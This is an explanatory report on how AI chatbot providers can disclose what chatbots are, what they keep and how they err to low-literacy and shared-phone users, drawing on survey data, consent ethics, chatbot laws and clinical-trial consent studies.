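# Explaining what AI chatbots are, remember and get wrong to people with little digital literacy

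## Who the users are and how chatbots reach them

An AI chatbot is a program that answers in conversation, by text or by voice. Most current chatbots run on a language model, which is software trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made such programs familiar. OpenAI has since reported its fastest growth in lower- and middle-income countries, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026). Many people there read little, share a phone with relatives or went online only a few years ago. The notices that come with chatbots mostly suit people who read small print, have their own account and already know roughly what the software does.

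Such notices are called disclosure, which covers anything a system or its provider tells or shows users about what the system is, what it keeps or where it fails. People need this information to decide whether to use a chatbot and how much to rely on its answers.

### Three overlapping groups of users

Some people who read little or not at all still go online. Hussain (2026), in *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%*, reports the Pakistani results of a 2025 survey by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. Of the women who knew about mobile internet but did not use it, 57% named difficulty with reading and writing as a barrier. Of the women who already used it, 31% said this difficulty held them back from using it more. Among men who knew about mobile internet but did not use it, 32% called reading and writing difficulties the most important reason, the same share as among women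 in that group.

Other users read well enough but are new to digital services. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) estimates that 17% of women in South Asia used mobile internet in 2017 and 51% in 2025. Roughly two in three of the women now online there have therefore come online since 2017. Newcomers who can read may still not know what a settings menu is for. ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists) are India's community health workers, usually women from the places they serve. New Lines Magazine's *India's Digital Health Push Is Overworking Its Front-Line Women* reports that some of them manage WhatsApp and YouTube but struggle with apps full of layered menus, English terms and complex forms.

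Other people go online through a relative or on a shared household phone, and they may be perfectly skilled. In rural India, 91.1% of women aged 15 to 24 had used the internet in the previous three months, but only 51.7% owned a phone, according to the Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025).

One person can belong to all of these groups. Anand Dixit, who trains health workers in Bihar, told New Lines Magazine that many ASHAs cannot read properly, although most have studied up to the eighth grade, and that their sons or husbands often fill in complex forms for them. But the groups have different needs. Someone who cannot read needs the message in speech or pictures. A newcomer who can read needs it without words like "account" and "settings", which assume knowledge she doesn't have yet. A woman who uses her husband's phone needs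 a message that will reach her, because a notice shown only at first use may have appeared to him instead.

### Literacy, digital literacy and AI literacy

Literacy here means being able to read and write well enough for daily life. Digital literacy is the ability to find, judge and use information and services on phones and computers. AI literacy is narrower and means knowing roughly what AI systems do, how they produce answers and how they go wrong.

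The line between reading and digital skill has shifted. Inaf, Brazil's survey of functional literacy, dates from 2001, and its 2018 edition convinced its organisers that it needed a broader overhaul for an increasingly digital world. Owning a smartphone also does not guarantee that someone uses the internet. In the 2024 survey behind GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025), 13% of Indian women with a smartphone did not use mobile internet, and two-thirds of those women had not heard of it.

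A person can also read and use a phone every day but have no experience of AI. For example, *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) studied 61 ASHAs, recruiting only women who had never used a chatbot built on a language model. Only 13.1% of them had left school by the end of middle school, and ASHAs talk to colleagues and supervisors mainly through WhatsApp. People can also learn about AI before they learn to read or use a phone well. Someone who cannot read can be told out loud that the voice on the phone belongs to a machine and that the machine makes mistakes.

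### How many people use chatbots

Headline figures on chatbot use mostly leave out people with little digital literacy. Pulse Nigeria's *Google report shows Nigerians use AI for learning and business* (2026) puts use in Nigeria at 88% of adults, but that figure applies only to people already online, because Ipsos, which ran the survey for Google in autumn 2025, sampled about 1,000 adults to represent the online population. GSMA found that 52% of Nigerian men and 35% of Nigerian women used mobile internet in 2024. Applying the 88% to those shares suggests that roughly 46% of all men and 31% of all women use chatbots. This estimate is crude because it combines surveys a year apart and assumes that women who are online use chatbots as much as men do. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), some 140 million Nigerians lived within mobile broadband coverage in 2025 but did not use mobile internet.

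According to Cetic.br's *50 million Brazilians already use AI* (2025), about 50 million people in Brazil use generative AI, which produces text, pictures or sound. They make up 32% of the country's internet users aged 10 and over, and use differs by income and education.

Most of the available figures for India and Pakistan describe people who already use ChatGPT. The Mainstream (2025) reported that 36% of Indians and 28% of Pakistanis used ChatGPT daily, based on a survey at the end of 2023. The Indian shares for daily, weekly, monthly and rare use add up to 100%, which leaves nobody who never uses it, so the percentages are almost certainly shares of ChatGPT users rather than of the whole population. A chatbot that needs a data connection can reach only people who use the internet. In Pakistan, Hussain reports, 53% of women and 58% of men used mobile internet in 2025.

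ChatGPT's users in these countries are young, and in India and Pakistan probably mostly male. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* notes a gender gap and finds that users aged 18 to 24 send the largest share of messages. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About three-quarters of the Indian and Pakistani participants were men. All participants did paid piecework online, so they were at ease with computers. Even in this group, personal matters made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. Health was a prominent subject in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English was prominent in Pakistan.

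The study leaves out people who come across AI inside WhatsApp or a search engine, which is more likely for someone who has never installed an app. People may also get a chatbot's answers through someone else. For example, ASHABot answers questions from ASHAs, who are community health workers in India, and they may then pass the answers on to families.

### Phone skills and shared phones

India's official survey from January to March 2025 allows a comparison of skill with ownership.

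| India, early 2025 | Rural women, 15 and over | Rural men, 15 and over | Rural women, 15 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a mobile phone in the last three months | 76.3% | 89.5% | 95.7% |
| Used the internet in the last three months | 57.6% | 72.1% | 91.1% |
| Sent a message with a file attached in the last three months | 50.9% | 67.2% | 80.4% |
| Own a mobile phone | 48.4% | 80.7% | 51.7% |

Sending a photograph on WhatsApp would count as sending an attachment, yet only about half of rural women reported sending one in the previous three months. Interviewers did not test people's skills, and a woman who sent no attachment in that period may still know how. Tewari (2025), in *Why India needs to urgently address gender gap in digital skills*, uses the same survey to argue that India's divide is now in skills rather than use. That seems right for older women, but among rural women under 25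 the skill is common and many lack a phone.

Borrowing phones fills part of that gap. According to GSMA, 35% of women using mobile internet in Pakistan in 2024 did so only on someone else's phone, compared with 6% of men. By 2025, those figures had fallen to 28% and 4%. In India, the 2024 figures were 18% of women and 7% of men. TelecomLead's *GSMA Report* gives no updated figures for India, but reports that women there still depend on other people's phones significantly more than men do. In Nigeria, another obstacle is that 40% of women and 29% of men own only a basic phone, which can make calls and send texts but cannot run a chatbot app. GSMA's survey does not cover Brazil.

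People who borrow a phone to go online get less practice, at least in Pakistan. Among Pakistani women who go online, 94% of those with their own internet phone do so every day, compared with 48% of those without one, though women whose families let them have a phone probably differ in other ways too. Over a third of the Pakistani women who knew of mobile internet but did not use it named family disapproval as a barrier. GSMA says women may not feel comfortable opening some services, such as maternal health apps, on a shared phone.

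In an invented case that combines these conditions, a Hindi voice chatbot on a messaging app answers questions about pregnancy. The household's only smartphone belongs to the husband. His wife, who is expecting their first child, can read a few words. She holds down the microphone button, asks her question and plays the answer aloud, often with her mother-in-law in the room. A teenage niece, who reads well, takes over when the app does something unexpected. An ASHA (a community health worker) visits occasionally.

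### How a language model produces an answer

Suppose the wife asks when her baby should have the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis. The correct answer in India is at birth or, if the family misses that, within the first year. A typical voice chatbot handles the question like this:

1. A speech-recognition program turns her spoken Hindi into text. (Some newer models work on the sound directly.)
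2. The chatbot's software adds the provider's standing instructions and, in some health services, passages from approved guidelines.
3. The language model breaks all this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token it knows is to come next.
4. The software selects one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text. The model then calculates again, and the cycle repeats until it reaches a token that marks the end.
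5. A speech program reads the finished text aloud.

The likelihoods come from training. Engineers run the model over a huge amount of text, have it predict each next token, and adjust billions of internal numbers to make the right token more likely. Further training on example answers and people's ratings gives the chatbot its helpful manner. What the model has learned about vaccines is stored in the same numbers as its grammar, not in a separate list of facts.

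This is why a wrong answer sounds as good as a right one. "BCG is due at birth" and "BCG is due at nine months" are equally fluent, and the same procedure produces both. The model learns grammar from nearly every sentence in its training text, but few sentences give the date for this vaccine, and some of those also give dates for other vaccines. So the model can get the grammar right and the date wrong. In a made-up example, if "birth" has a likelihood of 85% and "nine months" 10% when the model chooses the date, software that draws tokens in proportion to their likelihood will tell about one caller in ten to wait nine months.

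Many current chatbots look things up or work through a problem before they reply. Both reduce errors, but the chatbot still gives right and wrong answers in the same even voice. If the speech program gets the name of the vaccine wrong, the wife may hear a correct answer to a question she did not ask, without the hesitation that an unsure neighbour would probably show.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude (how far a person believes that a system is competent and well-meaning), while reliance is behaviour (whether she acts on what it says). The wife may think highly of the chatbot and still do as her mother-in-law tells her, or she may doubt it and follow its advice anyway because the clinic is far off and nobody else is awake.

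Overreliance means following wrong advice, and researchers measure it as the share of wrong answers that people follow. Calibrated trust, which measures reliance despite its name, is the share of right answers followed minus the share of wrong answers followed. Someone who follows 9 of 10 right answers and 6 of 10 wrong ones has an overreliance of 60% and a calibrated trust of 30 points (90% minus 60%).

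Wadhwa and colleagues use these definitions. They showed each ASHA four mock-up chatbot exchanges, with half the answers in the study deliberately wrong, and asked each time whether she would follow the advice. They chose this over trust ratings partly because people tend to give researchers agreeable ratings. However, what an ASHA tells a researcher about a mock-up may still differ from what she would do with a patient. Wadhwa and colleagues also caution that overreliance isn't necessarily foolish, since a health worker who follows bad advice in a fellow worker's voice may be giving the program the trust her colleagues have earned.

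Calibrated trust alone can hide large differences between users. People who follow every answer and people who follow none both score zero. A wary user who follows 4 of 10 right answers and 1 of 10 wrong ones scores 30 points, the same as the trusting user above. If both used a chatbot that gets 95 of 100 answers right, and their habits stayed the same, the trusting user would act on about 86 right answers and 3 wrong ones. The wary user would act on 38 right answers and, on average, half a wrong one. A warning that made the trusting user behave like the wary one would prevent two or three mistakes but also lead her to ignore about 48 right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the mistakes concern, because one wrong answer about bleeding in pregnancy can outweigh many right ones about diet.

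## What a disclosure has to achieve, in ethics and in law

Suppose the company behind the pregnancy chatbot plays a half-minute recorded message in Hindi when someone first opens the chat. The speaker explains that the voice in the chat belongs to a computer program, that the program can be wrong and that the company keeps users' questions. The company could consider its duty done once the recording has played. It could also require that the wife understand the message, or that she make better choices because of it. Or it could design the service to keep her safe even if she never hears the message.

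These standards lead to different products, and each has serious defenders, mostly in medical ethics and American consumer law. The medical arguments apply only partly to chatbots. A researcher who draws someone's blood wrongs that person unless they consent, and much the same is true of a company that keeps recordings of the wife's questions. But the company doesn't need her permission to answer a question about vaccines, so telling her that the answer may be wrong is more like printing a warning on a medicine bottle. Theories of consent therefore bear most directly on what the company tells her about her data.

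### Giving people the information

In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, the philosopher Sreenivasan (2007) argues against the usual view that consent to join a study is invalid if the participant doesn't understand what the researchers told her. He objects that this view treats an ideal as a minimum requirement and makes researchers alone responsible for whether participants understand. His main objection is that it would force researchers to stop many otherwise ethical studies, because participants so often have the "therapeutic misconception", mistaking a trial for treatment chosen to suit them.

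Millum and Bromwich also reject the usual view, but they do so by asking why each duty exists. They argue that a researcher who hides a risk gains improper control over the participant's choice, which is wrong even if the participant would not have understood the risk. Participants also need some understanding, because without it they aren't giving permission at all. On this account, researchers must tell people more than people must understand. A participant has to understand that someone is asking for her permission, what the permission is for, and that she can refuse.

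A chatbot company can make a similar case. It can record the message in plain Hindi and repeat it, but it cannot make the wife listen while she is cooking. As an adult, she arguably has the right to skip it. Publishing the message also lets the niece, the ASHA (the visiting health worker) or a journalist hold the company to it, and an official can easily check whether the company played it.

A company can give information without informing its users. *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?* (Cleaveland and Newman, 2023) describes how OpenAI communicated the risks of GPT-4, a language model it released that year. OpenAI published a 60-page document on the model's safety problems, while ChatGPT's opening screen listed three limitations. In the household, the husband opens the chat first and the message plays to him. The company's records then show that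 it informed the user, even if nobody else who uses the chat has heard the message.

Sreenivasan's argument also depends on the studies he defends being "otherwise perfectly ethical", and an ethics committee has normally judged their risks before researchers ask anyone to join. A chatbot may reach the household without any outside review. In that case, the user's own understanding may be the only safeguard, and a company has less excuse for proceeding without it.

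### Making sure people understand

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), distinguish two senses of informed consent. One is consent that satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system, such as a signature on the right form. The other is an autonomous authorisation, which a person gives intentionally, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. A patient can sign a valid form without consenting in the second sense.

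The main reason to demand comprehension is that the wife cannot permit a practice she does not know about. If she does not know that the company keeps her questions, she has not agreed to it, even if the company's records show that she has. Faden and Beauchamp ask only for substantial understanding, not complete understanding. She needs to know that strangers may be able to hear her questions later, but she does not need to know what a server is.

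Disclosure rules can even reduce understanding. Isles (2013), in *Understood Consent Versus Informed Consent*, reports that the typical information package for an Australian clinical trial grew from 7 pages in 2000 to 11 in 2005, largely because the law required more content. Yet people are unlikely to read a form longer than four pages. Isles wants researchers to aim for "understood consent" by explaining a study in person and then using teach-back, which means asking people to restate what they heard in their own words and correcting what they missed.

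In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that much of the debate over informed consent wrongly treats information as something one person can pour into another. Telling is an act between two people, and it succeeds only if the speaker fits it to the listener, so that she can follow it, see why it matters to her and judge whether to believe it. The formal Hindi term for artificial intelligence fails this test if the wife has never heard it, even when the recording is accurate and loud. Manson and O'Neill don't want speakers to cover everything, because a person who consents sets aside particular claims she has on others and mainly needs to know which ones.

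If a disclosure has to be understood, the company must decide what to do about people who still do not understand it. Isles doubts that researchers can obtain informed consent from someone who understands poorly even after repeated correction. But a patient left out of a trial usually still gets ordinary care, while the wife, if shut out of the chatbot, could have no answer at all at night. *Taking Respect Seriously* sets out the view, held by some critics, that respect for people does not oblige researchers to guarantee comprehension. One can accept this and still think that researchers must try hard to help people understand. Wieten, Blythe and Magnus note in *Informed Consent* that experts disagree about what poor understanding means for consent, so medicine has no settled rule for a company to borrow.

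On a shared phone, the person who accepts the disclosure may not be the person whose questions are stored. A husband who listens to the message, understands it and accepts has no standing to agree to the storage of his wife's questions. Her own agreement may not be free if her mother-in-law is in the room, since she can hardly object to the recording without inviting questions about what she wanted to ask.

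Understanding that the program makes mistakes also protects her less than one might hope. She may be able to explain this perfectly and still wait nine months for the BCG vaccine, because she cannot tell from the message that this answer is one of the mistakes.

### Improving people's decisions

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider judge disclosure by whether it informs people and improves their decisions, and they think it nearly always fails. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they review legal duties to inform borrowers, consumers, patients and criminal suspects, and the studies of what those duties achieved. They trace the failures to everyone involved. Lawmakers like disclosure because it looks like action and requires little of them. Companies have no reason to do it well. Recipients face long, difficult texts, and even short ones pile up because every bank, clinic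 and app adds its own. They also argue that disclosure often harms the people it should help. Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

Judging a notice by people's decisions is appealing because the wife gains nothing from knowing that the program can be wrong unless she then does something different, such as asking the ASHA to confirm the vaccine date. By this standard, a notice that everyone could repeat but nobody acted on would fail. The company could test its notice by comparing women who heard it with women who did not, and counting how many right and wrong answers each group followed.

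Several scholars dispute the verdict on disclosure. *The Regulatory Review*, an American online journal, ran a series of essays on Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book. One critic accuses them of ignoring many situations where mandatory disclosure seems to work, and another essay describes some of its successes. *Disclosure as Distribution* accepts their account of the practical effects but questions whether to call them a "failure". The answer depends on the notice's purpose, because a notice meant to put a company's promise on record can succeed even when hardly any customers read it.

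Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler wording will make disclosure work. Past failures don't seem enough to show that disclosure "cannot be fixed", but the critique rightly puts the burden of proof on the company. A company that shortens its message and has a friendly voice read it still has to show that people make better decisions afterwards.

If better decisions were all that mattered, the company could also lie. Suppose its chatbot answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, but the company falsely tells users that half the answers about bleeding are wrong. The false figure might frighten more women with bleeding into going straight to a clinic, which would be a good outcome, but people who care about consent would object even if nobody came to harm. It is also unclear who decides what counts as a better decision. The wife may understand the chatbot's correct advice about where to give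 birth and choose her mother's village anyway. A study that scores people on whether they follow correct answers would count her choice as a failure.

### Protecting people whether or not they understand

If notices often fail, a company or a government can try to remove the danger instead. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, urge policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then work out what kind would help. For the household, the company could have doctors check a fixed vaccine schedule and let the program take dates only from that. It could delete recordings after each answer. When someone mentions bleeding, the program could skip the usual conversation and immediately tell her to get medical help.

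These measures work even for someone who cannot read, missed the message or borrowed the phone. They also give the work to a company whose engineers and doctors can find out how often the program gets a vaccine date wrong, which the wife has no way to do.

Some critics go further and charge that disclosure shifts blame. One reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider in The Regulatory Review calls disclosure a "fig leaf" and argues that bad notices are a symptom of a society that has failed to regulate its markets and lets firms use disclosure to exploit consumers. In the household, the baby could miss the vaccine and the company could point out that it had warned the mother that answers could be wrong. She would then bear the loss because she had been warned, even though the warning gave her no way to avoid it.

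That charge is strong against notices that companies use as a legal defence, but weaker against notices in general, because a legislature can require a notice and still hold the company responsible. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a company that complies with the law's duties must still meet its duties under any other law.

The opposing complaint is that protection without disclosure is paternalistic, because it takes decisions away from adults without telling them. Whether it does depends largely on the measure. Checking the vaccine schedule overrides no choice the wife would make, since nobody wants a wrong date. Refusing to discuss contraception "for her safety" does take a decision away from her, and if the company kept the refusal secret, she could not object or look elsewhere. She also needs to know, before she asks a question, about protections that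 share what she says. If the company passes every mention of bleeding to a nurse, this may save her life, but a stranger would then know about her pregnancy and might call back on her husband's phone.

Even a company that prefers protection therefore has something to disclose. The protection also has to work. A fixed vaccine schedule covers dates, but a pregnant woman may ask questions that aren't on any list.

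### What European law asks for

Legislators have mostly required companies to give information and set conditions on how they give it. These are the rules closest to the household's chatbot, as of December 2026. The Indian rules matter most for a company that serves an Indian family.

| Rule | Applies from | What users must hear or see | Help for people who read little |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | That they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | The likely audience must find the notice easy to understand |
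| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | That a companion chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | None |
| New York, companion law | 5 November 2025 | That they are not communicating with a human | The notice may be spoken |
| India, data protection rules | May 2027 | Which personal data the company collects and why | Plain language, in English or any of 22 Indian languages |
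| India, synthetic media rules | 20 February 2026 | That realistic audio, pictures or video are artificial | A spoken label at the start of audio |
| China, labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | That text, audio, pictures or video come from AI | A spoken label or sound signal for audio |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI. It does not require them to say that the chatbot makes mistakes, so the company could drop that half of its Hindi message and still comply with this article. Data protection law separately covers what data companies keep.

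The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do not bind the courts, but they show what officials are likely to expect. A notice buried in the terms of use is not enough, and neither is a vague reference to an "assistant" or a technical statement that the system uses LLMs (large language models). In a voice service, the company should speak the notice at the start, because a tone alone is not enough. The Commission's example, "This is an AI-powered assistant", helps only a listener who already knows what AI is.

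Article 50 also requires notices to meet the applicable accessibility requirements, but this may not help people who never learned to read. The European Commission states that the clause adds no requirements of its own and refers companies to existing EU directives on public websites and on products and services. Those directives exist mainly to help people with disabilities, and being unable to read because one never learned is not in itself a disability.

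Other parts of the guidelines help her more. The Commission considers a notice clear only if the people likely to use the service can easily understand it. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, and its examples include health advice and users with lower literacy. A pregnancy chatbot for women who read little fits both examples. The company also could not easily argue that everyone knows they are talking to a machine. The exception for obvious cases applies only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt, and the company must take into account how much that audience knows about AI. If the general public can use a chatbot, including people with lower AI literacy, the company cannot rely on the exception.

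The guidelines also work fairly well for shared phones. Each new person's first conversation counts as a first interaction, and the company should give the notice at least once at the start of every session. A wife would hear it even if her husband had set up the chat. But the duty covers only people who deal with the system directly. If an ASHA puts a question to a chatbot and passes the answer on to a family, the company owes the family no notice, even though they may be the ones who act on the advice.

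According to the European Commission's web page introducing its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, notices should help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". The hope is that people will make better decisions, but companies do not have to measure whether they do, and knowing that a machine is speaking does not help the wife tell a right vaccine date from a wrong one. In practice, European law requires companies to give the information in a form that the audience should be able to understand, but not to check that anyone understood it.

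Companies that break Article 50 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, did not postpone the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. Within Article 50, it delayed only the requirement to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add those marks.

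The guidelines arrived late. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) is dated 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began, and it delayed formal adoption until translations were ready. The translations are now on the Commission's official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November.

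### Chatbot laws in American states

Eichen and Leong, in *Chatbot laws*, count 11 American states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. California's SB 243, a model for some of the others, covers "companion" chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes programs that companies use only for tasks such as customer service. A pregnancy chatbot that just answers questions might fall outside the law, but one that remembers how far along a woman is and asks each morning how she feels comes much closer to the definition of a companion chatbot.

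The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* requires a company to tell adults that its chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Unlike the European guidelines, its text does not adjust this standard for an audience that knows little about AI. A company could argue that any reasonable Californian recognises a chatbot, in which case a newcomer who does not would get no notice.

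The company must disclose more to users it knows are minors. It must tell them that they are dealing with AI and, in long conversations, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. This could easily fail on a shared phone. If the household were in California and the account were in the husband's name, the company might never learn that the teenage niece was using it.

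SB 243 also includes protections that do not depend on what users understand. Companion chatbots may not operate without a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

California went further in this direction in September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that a new law, SB 1119, limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires safety plans. Companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and may be liable if they fail to act. OpenAI supported the law. An alert may help a teenager at risk far more than a notice. But people also need to know about such protections,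 because a girl who fears her parents may tell a chatbot too much if she doesn't know they could be alerted, though she may say less if she does.

New York's law on AI companions likewise combines notices with procedures for responding to self-harm. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), companies must tell users clearly and regularly that they are dealing with AI. The statute requires a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and every three hours after that. If a husband and wife share a phone, he could get the day's only opening notice in the morning and she could miss it.

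The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* reports that Oregon and Washington have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* lists Utah, Colorado and Maine among the other states that require disclosure. Tennessee has banned AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals since July 2026. California also has a separate law on marking AI-generated content, but the legislature postponed its effective date to 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

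Together, these laws require only that adults be given information, and they add real protection mainly for minors and people at risk of suicide. They do not cover wrong advice about vaccines or medicines.

### India's and China's rules

India's rules would apply most directly to the household, and they cover data more fully than AI. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, a company that relies on consent must give a notice and offer it in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Eighth Schedule to the Indian constitution. The government's rules of November 2025 add that the notice must be understandable on its own and must describe the data and the purpose item by item in plain language. This duty begins in May 2027 under the timetable published with those rules.

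The choice of languages helps a newcomer who reads Hindi but not English. It may change little for the wife, because a company can offer all 22 languages in writing and she can read only a few words of one. The Act helps her in another way, by giving rights to the person the data is about rather than to the owner of the phone. Consent must also be informed and given through a clear affirmative action, and her husband's tap on "I agree" is hard to describe as her action.

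India's rules for online platforms have also covered AI-generated media since February 2026. Services that let people make realistic artificial audio, pictures or video must label the results, and audio must begin with a spoken notice. The rules are aimed at deepfakes (fabricated recordings of people or events), though they might also cover a lifelike chatbot voice. They do not cover plain text, and neither they nor the data rules impose a general duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

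China's labelling measures go further, requiring both a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's data, for text as well as pictures, sound and video. For audio, the accompanying national standard allows either a spoken label or a rhythm of short and long sounds that spells "AI" in Morse code. The rhythm is a clear example of a disclosure that doesn't inform, because very few listeners could know what it means. The European Commission would not accept a tone by itself.

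### A working standard for designers

None of these laws requires a company to find out whether users understood a notice, so a designer who wants more than compliance has to set a higher standard. Under a reasonable standard for the household's chatbot, everyone who starts a conversation would hear the few facts she can act on, in words she uses herself. Before launch, the company would check that women like the wife can explain those facts and say what they would do next, and it would rewrite the message until most of them can. Nobody would have to pass a test to get an answer. Where a mistake could kill, as with bleeding, the company would make the service safe without relying on the message, and it would tell users about any safeguard that passes on what they said. It would remain responsible for wrong answers even if it had played the message.

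This approach draws on both sides of the argument. Testing the message on a group before launch checks whether people generally understand it, without shutting out an individual who misses a point. Asking what they would do next tests whether it helps them make good decisions, and requiring every fact to be true stops the company from scaring them into those decisions with false claims. A group test is not enough for recordings, because each person has to consent for herself. If the company cannot tell whether the wife understood and agreed, the safer course is not to keep her questions.

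People who accept all this can still disagree about how many is "most". Eight in ten may be plenty for the fact that the voice is a machine, but far too few for advice on when to go to hospital. Sreenivasan could accept the standard as an aspiration but deny that a company which falls short has wronged anyone. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would probably put the money into the safeguards and doubt that the message is worth the half-minute it takes. The standard also doesn't settle what the company owes to a family that hears the chatbot's advice only from an ASHA, or how far it may go in protecting a woman who understands the risk and wants the answer anyway.

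## What consent studies found about explaining research to people who read little

Decades before ChatGPT, health researchers were measuring how well people understood what they were agreeing to. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Declaration of Helsinki of 1964 made informed consent a basic condition of medical research. Under the current Declaration, researchers should consider how they deliver information as well as what it contains. Researchers who test malaria drugs or HIV prevention have to work where those diseases are common, which often means recruiting adults who cannot read, sometimes in languages with no standard written form. These researchers have had to explain unfamiliar ideas out loud, and some went back later to check what people had understood.

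### What participants understand and what they miss

People who join a trial may have to understand two ideas that rarely come up elsewhere. Randomisation means that chance, rather than a doctor, decides which treatment each person gets. A placebo is a dummy treatment, such as a pill with no drug in it, that researchers give to some participants for comparison. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies from rich and poor countries and found that only about half of participants understood each idea.

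| What participants should know | Share who understood | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They can leave at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| Joining is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| What the study is for | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| The treatment may not help them | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| What randomisation is | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

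Some of these averages are probably too high. People did worse on several points, including the right to leave, when they had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Tam and colleagues also found no measurable improvement in understanding over 30 years. They suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, or that researchers have not tried hard enough to explain them. Tam and colleagues may also have had too little data to detect a change.

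Participants in low-income countries were less likely to understand randomisation, or to know that they could refuse or leave. *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* (Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues, 2015) cites a systematic review of African studies in which an average of 47% of participants understood basic research concepts. Such an average can hide big differences within one country. *The reality of informed consent*, another review, cites a study in Mali by Krosin and colleagues, in which 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary.

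Many participants also have the therapeutic misconception, which Appelbaum and colleagues first described in 1982 after interviewing psychiatric patients who had joined trials. *Expression of therapeutic misconception amongst Egyptians* describes two forms of it. A participant may believe that doctors chose her drug or dose to suit her, when chance or a fixed plan decided it. She may also expect far more benefit than the study is likely to bring. The 62.4% in the table mainly concerns expected benefit, and it implies that more than a third of participants didn't realise the treatment might fail. *Beyond translations, perspectives for researchers to consider to enhance comprehension* (Busisiwe, Seeley and colleagues, 2023) reports that caregivers in one South African study thought joining would protect their infants from HIV.

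Consent rates are a further hint that many people agree without weighing what they have heard. Patterson, Pant and colleagues (2021), in *Informed consent rates for neonatal randomized controlled trials*, compared 200 trials on newborn babies. The median trial in poorer countries got consent from 95.6% of the families it approached, compared with 82.7% in rich countries. In rich countries, the median was 85.9% for trials without a placebo and 70% for trials with one, while in poorer countries it was between 95% and 96% for both.

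It would be surprising if thousands of families had understood that their baby might get a dummy treatment and almost none of them had minded. Some parents might have understood and still agreed, since a trial can offer better care than the local clinic. India also accounts for a large share of the trials from poorer countries. Patterson and colleagues say their findings raise serious concerns about whether participants are protected enough.

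### A video against a spoken explanation in the Gambia

Afolabi and colleagues tested whether a better explanation could improve understanding among people taking part in a trial to find the right dose of the drug primaquine for people who carried the malaria parasite without feeling ill. Between August 2013 and March 2014, they enrolled 311 adults, most of them women and about 77% with no formal education. They randomly assigned 155 to a video and 156 to the usual consent procedure.

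In the 19-minute video, members of the trial team acted out what would happen to participants, and voice-overs explained the scenes in Mandinka, Fula or Wolof. Animations showed side effects that are hard to act, such as headache and dark urine. A field assistant chose the participant's language and played the video on a laptop in a quiet room. In the comparison group, a trained field worker who was a native speaker of the participant's language explained the English information sheet aloud, which took 30 to 35 minutes.

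Everyone then answered 26 recorded questions in their own language, while an interviewer entered the replies on a laptop. Nine of the questions were open-ended. The median score was 64% in the video group and 40% in the comparison group, and the video group still scored higher at each of four further visits over 28 days.

Focus groups with 119 of the participants partly explained the scores. Most people who had heard the usual explanation could not describe the risks, and they felt strongly that it was morally wrong to leave the study early. Most of those who had seen the video said they could leave whenever they liked. One had always assumed that "our doctors will be angry if we leave before the end". A man who had seen the video compared the dark urine the drug can cause to *wonjo*, a red hibiscus drink, which suggests he had related the warning to something he knew.

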